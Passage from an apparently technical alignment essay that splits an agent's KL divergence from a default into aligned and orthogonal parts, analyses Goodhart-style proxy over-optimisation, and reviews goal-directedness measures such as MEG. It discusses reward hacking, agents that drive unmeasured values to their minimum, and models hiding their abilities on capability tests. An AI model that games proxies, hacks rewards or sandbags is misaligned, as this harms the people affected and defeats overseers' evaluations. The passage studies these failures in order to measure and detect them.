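Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, called p* the I-projection of the default p and described the identity as an "analogue of Pythagoras' theorem". In this analogy, KL divergence corresponds to squared distance, and p, p* and q are the corners of a triangle with its right angle at p*, so D(q‖p) is the squared length of the hypotenuse. Solomon Kullback had already shown that if a distribution of the exponential form meets the constraints, it is the closest such distribution to p and the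 identity holds. Csiszar worked out when the closest distribution must have that form.

He also warned against relying too heavily on the geometry, and gave an example with infinitely many constraints on averages where the identity fails. With our single constraint, on expected utility, the identity holds when there are finitely many outcomes. If there are infinitely many outcomes and utilities are unbounded, a closest distribution may not exist.

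If an agent raises expected utility to its maximum, no finite λ gives p*. Instead, p* is the default restricted to the best outcomes. The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* shows that the identity still holds. For example, an agent that makes outcome 1 certain diverges from the default by 2 bits. The closest equally good distribution, p*, divides the probability evenly between outcomes 1 and 2, so the aligned and orthogonal components are 1 bit each.

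*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result using only algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The derivation also shows that p* is closer to q than any other tilt of p by u, at any positive or negative strength. The orthogonal component therefore also measures how far the agent's results are from those of the closest agent that only pursues human utility or only opposes it.

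Dymetman recounts how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training each rediscovered the exponential formula. The split doesn't seem to be in the alignment literature, so we are applying a standard identity to a question Kullback and Csiszar didn't address.

### Three agents

For the agent above, the two components are

D(p*‖p) = 3/4 · log₂ 3/2 + 1/4 · log₂ 1/2 ≈ 0.19 bits,

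D(q‖p*) = 3/4 · log₂ 2 + 0 + 1/8 · log₂ 1 + 1/8 · log₂ 1 = 0.75 bits.

The two parts add up to the original 0.94 bits. The 0.75 bits come from moving probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, though humans consider the two equally good. An agent that wanted only to help could have produced the same benefit with a fifth of the divergence.

A second agent gives the four outcomes probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 3/4 and 0, which lowers expected utility to 1/4. A third gives them probabilities 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0, which rules out half of the outcomes but leaves expected utility at 1/2.

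| Achieved probabilities | Expected u | p* | Aligned | Orthogonal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | +0.19 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 1/8, 1/8, 3/4, 0 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 | −0.19 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3/4, 1/8, 0, 1/8 | 7/8 | 7/16, 7/16, 1/16, 1/16 | +0.46 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.94 bits |

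The sign of the aligned component distinguishes the first two agents, which their total divergence couldn't do. The third agent changes the world more than either of them but doesn't change expected utility. The last row shows the most helpful of the 0.94-bit agents from earlier. Nearly half of that agent's divergence was necessary for the benefit, compared with a fifth for the first agent.

Once we have fixed p and u, the aligned component and expected utility determine each other, so the aligned component adds no information about how well people fare. Its advantage is that it has the same unit as the rest of the divergence. But it isn't proportional to the gain in expected utility. In this example, the aligned component can't exceed 1 bit, the amount needed to ensure that humans get outcome 1 or 2. The first half of the possible gain takes 0.19 bits and the second half takes 0.81, so a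 small aligned component can correspond to a large change in expected utility.

A large orthogonal component can be harmless. If a family doesn't mind where the cups go, a housekeeper who always puts them on the same shelf produces many orthogonal bits.

### Weak optimisation pressure

The split works for any q. If the agent tilts the default only slightly by a proxy g, we can also predict the two components.

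We need to know how quickly expected human utility changes as the agent pushes harder. When k increases slightly, the logarithm of q_k(x) changes at the rate g(x) − E[g], where E[g] is the current average of the proxy. Outcomes that score above that average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each outcome's change in probability by its human utility and adding up gives

rate of change of expected u = Σ q_k(x) · (g(x) − E[g]) · u(x) = Cov(u, g).

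The covariance is positive when outcomes that score well on the proxy also tend to be good for humans, and negative when they tend to be bad. We compute it under q_k, which starts at the default probabilities. Replacing u by g in the formula shows that the proxy's average rises at the rate Var(g), which is never negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses these two rates to state when a proxy misleads. Over any range of k where the covariance with true value is zero or negative, the proxy keeps rising while true value stalls or falls.

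There is an exact formula for the total change as well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on the tendency of trained chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, derives it for the average of any quantity when training tilts a model by a reward. In our notation,

E_q[u] − E_p[u] = Cov_p(u, exp(k·g)) / Z.

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also writes the gain in expected utility as the covariance between u and exp(k·g)/Z, the factor by which tilting multiplies each outcome's probability. For the earlier proxy that rewards only outcome 1, with k at ln 9, the values of exp(k·g) are 9, 1, 1 and 1. Their average Z is 3, and their covariance with u is 1. Dividing this covariance by Z gives a gain of 1/3, which matches the rise in expected utility from 1/2 to 5/6.

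Now for the cost. The divergence of the tilt from the default grows at the rate k·Var(g), so for small k it is about k²·Var(g)/2 nats. Over the same range expected human utility has changed by about k·Cov(u, g). To produce that change by tilting with u directly, we would need a strength of λ = k·Cov(u, g)/Var(u), at a cost of λ²·Var(u)/2 nats. Dividing this cost by the agent's total gives

aligned share of D(q‖p) ≈ Cov(u, g)² / (Var(u)·Var(g)) = ρ²,

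where ρ is the correlation between human utility and the proxy under the default. The sign of ρ says whether the aligned component is positive or negative. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of either function, so the formula passes the invariance test for utility.

The aligned share of the divergence is ρ², the square of the proxy's correlation with u, so for an imperfect proxy it is smaller than the correlation itself. With a correlation of 0.9, 81 per cent of the divergence is aligned. With a correlation of 0.5, only 25 per cent is aligned, so the agent needs four times the divergence to help people as much as an agent tilting by u. At a given divergence D, measured in nats, expected utility rises by about ρ·√(2D) standard deviations of u. This gain is proportional to ρ rather than ρ², so the agent with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half of the possible gain.

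Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same fraction differently in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxy is the true reward u plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When the proxy score is d above its mean, the expected true reward is d × Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(noise)) above its own mean. They interpret this as optimisation power dividing between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. For such a proxy, the fraction is exactly ρ². The match depends on the proxy and the true reward having the same units, because doubling the proxy would halve their fraction but leave ρ² unchanged.

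If u and g are jointly normal under the default, the squared-correlation formula is exact at every strength, because tilting shifts their means without changing their variances. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) has a closely related result for normally distributed rewards, comparing a tilt by an approximate reward with a tilt by the true one. The divergence between the two tilts is 1 − R² times the default's divergence from the true tilt, where R² is the share of the true reward's variance that the approximation captures.

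The geometry also explains why the orthogonal component is usually larger. According to *Information Theory and Statistics*, the divergence of a small change to a distribution over m outcomes is about half the sum of m − 1 squares, one for each independent direction in which the probabilities can move. Only one of those directions changes expected utility. For a small change in a random direction, the aligned share of the divergence averages one third with four outcomes and about one millionth with a million outcomes. If an agent's changes have no particular connection with human utility, almost all of the divergence will therefore be orthogonal.

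### When the pressure increases

The squared correlation gives only the starting value of the aligned component's share of the divergence. For the proxy that rewards outcome 1 alone, that share starts at 1/3, reaches 44 per cent (0.35 of 0.79 bits) at k = ln 9, and approaches one half as k grows without limit. The formula therefore underestimates the aligned share for this proxy when optimisation is strong.

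It can also be far too optimistic. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent that tilts the default a "Boltzmann optimizer". It describes a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Letting both trains go straight has a human value of 0.9. Turning only the second is worth 0.7 and turning only the first 0.4, because turning slows a train down. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The agent assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a value of 1.

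Suppose that by default each safe setting has a probability of 30 per cent and the crash 10 per cent. The correlation between human value and the agent's value is then 0.29, so under weak pressure about 9 per cent of the divergence is aligned, with a positive sign.

| k | Crash probability | Expected human utility | Aligned | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 18% | 0.620 | +0.004 bits | 0.15 bits |
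| 5 | 27% | 0.595 | −0.0002 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 10 | 44% | 0.487 | −0.11 bits | 1.02 bits |

At first the agent raises expected human utility by moving trains from the slow settings to the fast one. Expected human utility peaks at around k = 2.3 and then falls, and by k = 5 it is just below its default value. The correlation under p does not predict this fall, because it depends mostly on outcomes that are common by default, and the agent is making a rare outcome common. The result also depends heavily on the choice of default. If all four settings start out equally likely, the correlation is −0.13 and the agent does harm from the start.

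*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the same loss of correlation when an optimiser keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. As extreme proxy errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, the correlation among those candidates can fall to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, or below zero, which makes it harmful. The exact split still holds in all these cases, but we have to calculate it from the q that the agent actually achieved.

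### The same idea with the divergence reversed

Garrabrant's measure counts any disturbance beyond the least necessary as wasted motion. It uses D(p‖p′), whereas the aligned component uses D(p*‖p). The two values are close for agents that raise expected utility moderately. The first of our three agents scores 0.21 bits on Garrabrant's measure and has an aligned component of 0.19 bits. The safe action in the earlier example, which guarantees the middle of three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, scores 0.14 bits on Garrabrant's measure and has an aligned component of 0.12 bits.

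For losses, the two quantities mean different things. The gamble between the worst and best of those three outcomes scores −0.02 bits on Garrabrant's measure and has an aligned component of −0.03 bits. The first figure is how many bits it would take to undo the loss, and the second is the divergence needed to take the default down to the gamble's expected utility. Which is more useful depends on whether the purpose is to measure how hard a loss is to repair or how hard it is to cause.

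The wasted motion differs much more. Each of our three agents makes some outcome impossible that could have happened by default, so D(p‖q) and the wasted motion are infinite for all of them. Even when every divergence is finite, the parts don't sum to the total if the default comes first. Take an agent that achieves 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Its divergence measured from the default is 0.42 bits, but the two steps through the closest equally good distribution are 0.21 and 0.32 bits, which sum to 0.53. In the other direction, the steps are 0.19 and 0.26 bits, which sum to the total of 0.45. We therefore have to put the achieved distribution first to get a remainder we can interpret.

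The aligned component isn't convex-linear, and neither is Garrabrant's measure. If someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run the first agent or do nothing, the aligned component falls from 0.19 to 0.05 bits, which is about a quarter of its original value instead of the half that convex-linearity would give.

### What the orthogonal component contains

Two kinds of change leave expected utility unchanged. An agent can move probability between outcomes that humans consider equally good, as the first agent does with outcomes 1 and 2. It can also change how widely utility varies while keeping the average the same. The safe action's orthogonal component of 1.46 bits comes entirely from replacing a spread of utilities with a guaranteed one.

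We can separate the two. A lemma in *Steered Not Stirred* shows that tilting by a score never changes the relative probabilities of outcomes with equal scores, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. So p* and p agree about the relative probabilities within each level of human utility, and the chain rule gives

D(q‖p*) = D(utility levels under q ‖ utility levels under p*) + Σ q(level) · D(q within level ‖ p within level).

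The last term grows when we describe outcomes more finely. In the earlier case where outcome 1 always came with rain, the first agent's total rose by 0.75 bits. If humans don't care about the rain, that whole increase is orthogonal, and the aligned component stays at 0.19. Further distinctions that humans don't care about can add more orthogonal bits without changing the aligned component. We can therefore make the aligned share of an agent's divergence as small as we like by including enough irrelevant detail. For a language model, the outcomes are whole texts, so consistently choosing one spelling over another adds to its divergence even if no reader minds.

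One remedy is to merge all outcomes with equal utility before measuring. The first agent's orthogonal component then disappears, leaving 0.19 bits in total, and splitting outcomes into rainy and dry versions cannot restore it. Merging is safe only if the outcomes to which u assigns equal utility really are equally good. If u leaves out something that people value, merging discards the evidence of what happened to it.

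Suppose the four outcomes describe a patient, and u depends only on whether the patient recovers, which happens in outcomes 1 and 2. Outcomes 1 and 3 are painful, and the other two are painless. The third agent, which gives the outcomes probabilities 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0, makes pain certain, but the split with u gives an aligned component of zero and an orthogonal component of 1 bit. If the patient values freedom from pain as much as recovery, the correct utilities are 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the agent lowers expected utility from 1 to 1/2. The aligned component is now −0.38 bits and the orthogonal component is 0.62 bits, although the agent's behaviour and the total of 1 bit haven't changed. An agent that made pain impossible would also have an aligned component of zero under u, so leaving pain out of the utility function can hide benefits as well as harms.

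Misjudging the size of a harm has a similar effect. In the railway example at k = 5, a crash is nearly three times as likely as it is by default, but the aligned component is almost zero because the benefit of faster trains offsets the added risk in expected utility. If the crash has a utility of −5 instead of 0, expected human utility at the same k falls from 0.10 to −0.78, and the aligned component becomes −0.14 bits.

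An agent that optimises strongly is unlikely to leave the omitted things unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models human utility as depending on several attributes of the world, and gives the agent a proxy that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, and the agent's optimisation converges to a final state, then every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. This happens because the agent takes resources from attributes that don't raise the proxy. If our u omits the same attributes as the proxy, all of that damage falls in the orthogonal component.

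Adding up separate decisions can also hide harm. Suppose an agent faces the four-outcome situation twice, independently, and total human utility is the sum of the two results. It acts like the first agent in one case and like the second in the other. The two decisions have aligned components of +0.19 and −0.19 bits when measured separately. Together they leave expected total utility unchanged, so the combined aligned component is zero and all 1.88 bits are orthogonal. If the two decisions affect different people, treating the loss as cancelled assumes that one person's gain makes up for the other's loss.

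## Estimating from behaviour how far an agent pursues a given utility

To calculate the aligned component, we need the probabilities of the outcomes that an agent achieves. When an agent acts step by step, we often have only a record of its actions in various situations and a guess about its goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show how to score such a guess. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system as far as doing so helps us predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much the guessed goal helps us predict the agent's actions.

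### The score

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a utility function u, there are many levels of expected utility that an agent could reach, from the worst to the best. At each level, MacDermott and colleagues pick the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Including every level allows for agents that pursue u incompetently. We can label the policies in this family by k, the strength of optimisation. At k = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and at negative k it works against u. The score is

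MEG_u(π) = max over k of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_k(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ],

where a_t is the agent's action at step t, s_t is the situation and n_t is the number of available actions. The first logarithm is higher when the model π_k gave more probability to what the agent did. The second is the result of a uniform guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best predictor has k = ln 2, which gives the cheese side the same 80 per cent probability. Its average log-probability is −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

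Choosing the best k makes the score independent of the scale of u, because doubling the utilities halves the best k. If we fixed k at 1, doubling the utilities would change the average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018 nats.

The score can't be negative, because the family always includes the uniform policy, and it can't exceed the sum of log n_t. An agent reaches that maximum if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. When several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal. In our four-outcome example, where two outcomes are equally good, the highest possible score is 1 bit.

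### The link to the aligned component

Suppose the agent makes a single decision, each action leads to its own outcome and the default p is uniform. MEG is then exactly the size of the aligned component. MacDermott and colleagues don't make this connection, but it follows from the projection identity. For any tilt q_k of the default by u,

E_q[log(q_k/p)] = D(q‖p) − D(q‖q_k).

MEG maximises the left-hand side, which is largest when q_k is as close as possible to q. The closest tilt is p*, which has the same expected utility as q. The maximum is therefore D(q‖p) − D(q‖p*), which equals D(p*‖p) by the projection identity.

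For the agent that achieves 3/4, 0, 1/8 and 1/8, the average of log₂(p*/p) is 0.19 bits, the same as its aligned component. (The mouse's 0.19 is in nats, so the match with that figure is a coincidence.)

The agent that lowers expected human utility to 1/4 also scores 0.19 bits, because MEG is the same for u and −u. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues explain that they want to measure how unlikely it is that a result was an accident. For example, someone who gets every question wrong in a long true-or-false exam probably knows the answers. They suggest that anyone who wants a negative score in such cases can multiply MEG by the sign of the difference between the agent's expected utility and that of the random policy. We need this signed version to measure harm, and under the conditions above it is the aligned component, including its sign.

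The equality can fail if actions don't determine outcomes. Suppose a green button leads to a good outcome 75 per cent of the time and a red button does so 25 per cent of the time. An agent that always presses green has a MEG of 1 bit, since it always takes the only optimal action. But it only raises the probability of a good outcome from 50 to 75 per cent, which is an aligned component of 0.19 bits. The values differ because MEG measures how far the agent's choices are from random, while the aligned component measures how far the outcomes are from the default. They can also differ if the default isn't random action, as is usual for chatbots.

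### Computing it over many steps

MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of an action includes what it makes possible later, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

Q_k(a, s) = E[ utility now + (1/k) · log Σ exp(k · Q_k(a′, s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. At the last step only the first term remains. The policy π_k then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(k · Q_k(a, s)). For large positive k, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action, so the policy plans for a competent future self. For smaller k, it allows for future mistakes.

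To find the best k, the algorithm uses the fact that the predictive score changes with k at the rate

E_π[u] − E_π_k[u].

The algorithm raises k if the agent gets more utility than the model predicts, lowers k if the agent gets less, and stops when the two utilities are equal. The score has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfectly optimal agent, k grows without limit but the score approaches a finite value.

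This formula also shows that, in a given task, MEG depends on the agent only through its expected utility. Every agent's score is zero at k = 0, and expected utility is the only property of the agent that affects the score's slope at each k. Two agents that behave completely differently therefore get the same MEG if they achieve the same expected utility.

If we don't know which utility function the agent pursues, we can search over utility functions too. MacDermott and colleagues represent u with a neural network and adjust it together with k. This raises the utility of states that the agent visits more often than the model predicts, and lowers that of states it visits less often. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

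### The experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

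One experiment used agents that act at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise take the best action. The other used optimal agents and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The scores are in nats.

| Agent | MEG for the task's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
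| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The score for the task's reward falls as the goal gets larger, except for a slight rise from three squares to four. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best utility found stays high. The optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does.

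In the first row, the search over utility functions did worse than the task's own reward, which is also a utility function over states. If the network can represent that reward, the search fell short of the maximum by at least 3.5 nats on average, even in a world of 40 squares.

The results for partly random agents are more troubling. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4 nats for the reward it is pursuing, but 26.1 for another utility function. The likely reason is that MEG's models make mistakes less often when they lose more reward, whereas this agent is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour. Its mistakes lose so much reward that only a model with a low k has the same average reward. An earlier measure by Orseau and colleagues instead assumed that agents make mistakes uniformly at random.

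### Weak and indifferent agents

MEG can't distinguish an agent that tries hard but lacks ability from one that could do better but doesn't try. In our four-outcome example, an agent that achieves an expected utility of 3/4 scores 0.19 bits, whether that is the best it can do or it could have guaranteed a good outcome.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of MEG, although Tom Everitt was also one of its inventors. They propose comparing the agent with the best that its own capabilities allow:

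GD = (agent's expected reward − random agent's) / (best expected reward with the same capabilities − random agent's).

The weak agent now scores 1 and the indifferent one scores 1/2. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score. GD is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of utility.

To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. They tested how accurately the model estimates one block's height when that is its whole task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that accurately, and compared them with the towers it actually built. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times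 each with three, four and five blocks available.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of their capabilities on the tower task, though the shortfall was within the margin of error. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its GD was lower. This suggests that the score measures something other than ability. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

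The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the parts. A model that also holds back on the parts will look less capable than it is, and its GD will be too high. This is a serious weakness if we suspect a model of hiding its abilities.

Whether to correct for capability depends on what we want to know. To measure how an agent's actions have affected people, we should give the weak and indifferent agents the same score, because they left people equally well off. To predict what would happen if an agent's instructions or incentives changed, we need to tell the two apart, because only the indifferent agent is able to pursue the utility further than it has.

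Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, agree that capability confounds behavioural measures, and add that a system with other goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, navigate grid mazes, and compared its moves with the best route. In one test the maze contained a key but no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A score for the stated goal would count these moves only as lost utility, but they clearly aren't random. MEG's search over utility functions might detect the attraction to the key if the variables included whether the model holds it.

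Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of where the model and its goal were. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could help distinguish an agent that misjudges where the goal is from one that isn't heading for it.

### Choosing the variables and the horizon

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables u can refer to. If u can be any function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so it would be pointless to score a language model this way on the text it writes. For a single decision, if u can be any function of the outcomes, some utility function has a tilt that matches q as closely as we like. The best score is then the whole divergence D(q‖p), which measures only how far the agent moved outcomes. It exceeds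 the score for human utility by exactly the orthogonal component.

Leaving variables out has the opposite effect. If an agent pursues something we didn't think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal.

The score also depends on the time horizon. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb on its left, worth 1, or go right and then eat a piece of cheese, worth 3. It always chooses the cheese. If we count only the first step, the mouse turns down food and gets a signed score of −1 bit. If we count both steps, it scores +2 bits. Longer tasks can also raise the score by adding decisions. For example, an agent that faces the four-outcome situation twice and acts the same way each time scores 0.38 bits for total utility.

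MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps when u is unknown. If today's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, an agent must score at least as high for the best utility function over tomorrow as for the best one over next week. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far ahead. But the utility function for tomorrow can differ from the one for next week, so the theorem doesn't justify leaving out the later outcomes that a fixed human utility depends on.

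*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a broader objection, concluding that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of its counterexamples are weak. One is a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. Every policy in that maze has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero bits still means the behaviour is no evidence of a goal.

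Their point about how finely to describe goals is stronger. A mouse may behave the same way in a given maze whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just a full stomach. If the corresponding utility functions agree about every policy available there, MEG gives them all the same score. We can tell them apart only by changing the maze, for example by swapping the cheese for other food.

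Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other does, and a full model of this quickly becomes intractable. We can still calculate MEG for one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed, but the score may change if the other's behaviour changes.

Even a high score applies only to the situations in which we observed the agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ at the first step and so end up in different parts of the environment. They suggest deliberately changing the environment and testing how the agent responds, since a real goal should still predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits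 on how well we can predict an agent in a new environment from behaviour alone, even if the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions.

To use MEG to measure harm, someone must also write down human utility. Searching over utility functions doesn't avoid this. The search might reveal that a content recommender is steering its users' preferences, even if we had no idea in which direction. But to judge whether the steering is bad for them, we would still need a separate account of what people want. If that account omits something, as u omitted pain in the earlier example of the patient, the score will omit it too.

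## What counts as harmful

A negative aligned component means that an agent has left people worse off than they would have been by default. But people also call an agent harmful when it still does some good and a weaker version would do more, and they may want a stronger word for an agent that destroys nearly everything. As an agent pushes harder on an imperfect proxy, expected human utility can cross four thresholds:

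1. The turning point, where a little more pressure lowers expected human utility. The covariance of u and g under the current distribution turns negative there.
2. The baseline value, which is expected human utility if nobody deploys an agent.
3. Catastrophe, where the loss is large on some scale that we still have to choose.
4. The worst case, where expected human utility approaches that of the worst possible outcome.

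An agent may cross some of these thresholds and never reach the others. For example, if the worst possible outcome is a broken vase, an agent can reach the worst case without causing a catastrophe.

### The turning point

Suppose an agent has a job to do. In outcome 1 nothing gets done, in outcome 2 the job goes well, and outcome 3 is a rare disaster that scores even higher on the proxy than outcome 2.

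| Outcome | Default probability | Proxy g | Human utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2 | −10 |

By default the proxy looks good, with a correlation of 0.78 with human utility. If the agent tilts the default by g with strength k, and we write x for exp(k), expected human utility is

E[u] = (0.499x − 0.01x²) / (0.5 + 0.499x + 0.001x²).

Its slope is zero at x ≈ 5.89, and it returns to its starting value at x ≈ 23.3.

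| k | D(q‖p) | Probability of outcome 3 | Expected u | Aligned | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.4% | 0.69 | +0.11 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1.77 | 0.42 bits | 1.0% | 0.75 | +0.18 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 3.15 | 0.89 bits | 4.3% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.89 bits |
| 5 | 2.23 bits | 23% | −1.51 | −1.17 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 10 | 9.61 bits | 98% | −9.76 | −9.57 bits | 0.04 bits |

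At first the agent mostly moves probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, which people like. By k = 1.77 outcome 1 has little probability left to move, and the growing chance of disaster cancels any further gain. Between k = 1.77 and k = 3.15, people are still better off with the agent than without it, but a weaker agent would be better. Beyond k = 3.15 they would be better off without it, and as k grows without limit, expected utility tends to −10.

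The aligned component changes sign at the baseline, not at the turning point. An agent at 0.8 bits has a positive aligned component even though it is already past the turning point. To find the turning point, we need the covariance under q or measurements at two levels of optimisation pressure.

An early rise like this doesn't require a proxy that holds much information about human preferences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that maximises k times its proxy reward minus a KL penalty. They prove that, however few bits about human preferences the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some k at which the agent does better than any policy chosen without information about those preferences. The proof assumes that some of the best such policies can turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks'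 Law, doesn't guarantee that a designer will find a suitable proxy.

Expected utility can also fall first and rise later. If we keep the same probabilities and proxy scores but change the human utilities to 1, 0 and 2, expected utility drops from 0.50 to 0.12 at around k = 2.7 and then climbs towards 2. So a fall in human utility doesn't prove that further pressure would make things worse.

The literature on Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) has its own names for these cases, but it uses "strong" for both the turning point and the worst case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses "strong" in the same way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's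 law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) formally defines the strong case as the one where the goal goes to its minimum.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose outcome 3 in our example has a utility of 0.6 instead of −10. As optimisation increases, expected utility then rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and falls back towards 0.6. People lose about a third of their peak utility to over-optimising, but they never drop below the baseline or reach the minimum.

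Majka and El-Mhamdi also define a benign case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero while the goal keeps rising to its maximum. This happens when the goal and the proxy's error are jointly normal, the goal has the larger variance, and the optimiser keeps only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff m. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For high cutoffs,

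E[goal | proxy > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

A falling correlation between the proxy and the goal is not in itself a sign of harm. When the agent imposes a cutoff, the correlation disappears because the surviving candidates all have nearly the same proxy score, which leaves little variation for the goal to correlate with. If the agent tilts the default instead, the correlation doesn't change.

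The sign of a + c, the covariance of goal and proxy, determines whether optimising the proxy raises or lowers the goal. This covariance can't be negative when the goal varies more than the error, which is why the result includes that condition. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the factor is −1/6, so optimising the proxy lowers the goal from the start.

### Falling below the baseline

Most definitions of harm compare what happened with some alternative. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, needed such an alternative to define reward hacking, where a system does well on its proxy and badly on the true objective. They argue that a definition needs a threshold of true reward, because a system that produces mediocre results hasn't necessarily hacked its reward. The definition also has to exclude proxies that were never reasonable, such as the exact negative of what developers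 want, because optimising those would predictably produce bad results.

They meet both requirements by choosing a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives like a typical human, but when a learning algorithm optimises average speed, commutes get worse than under the base policy.

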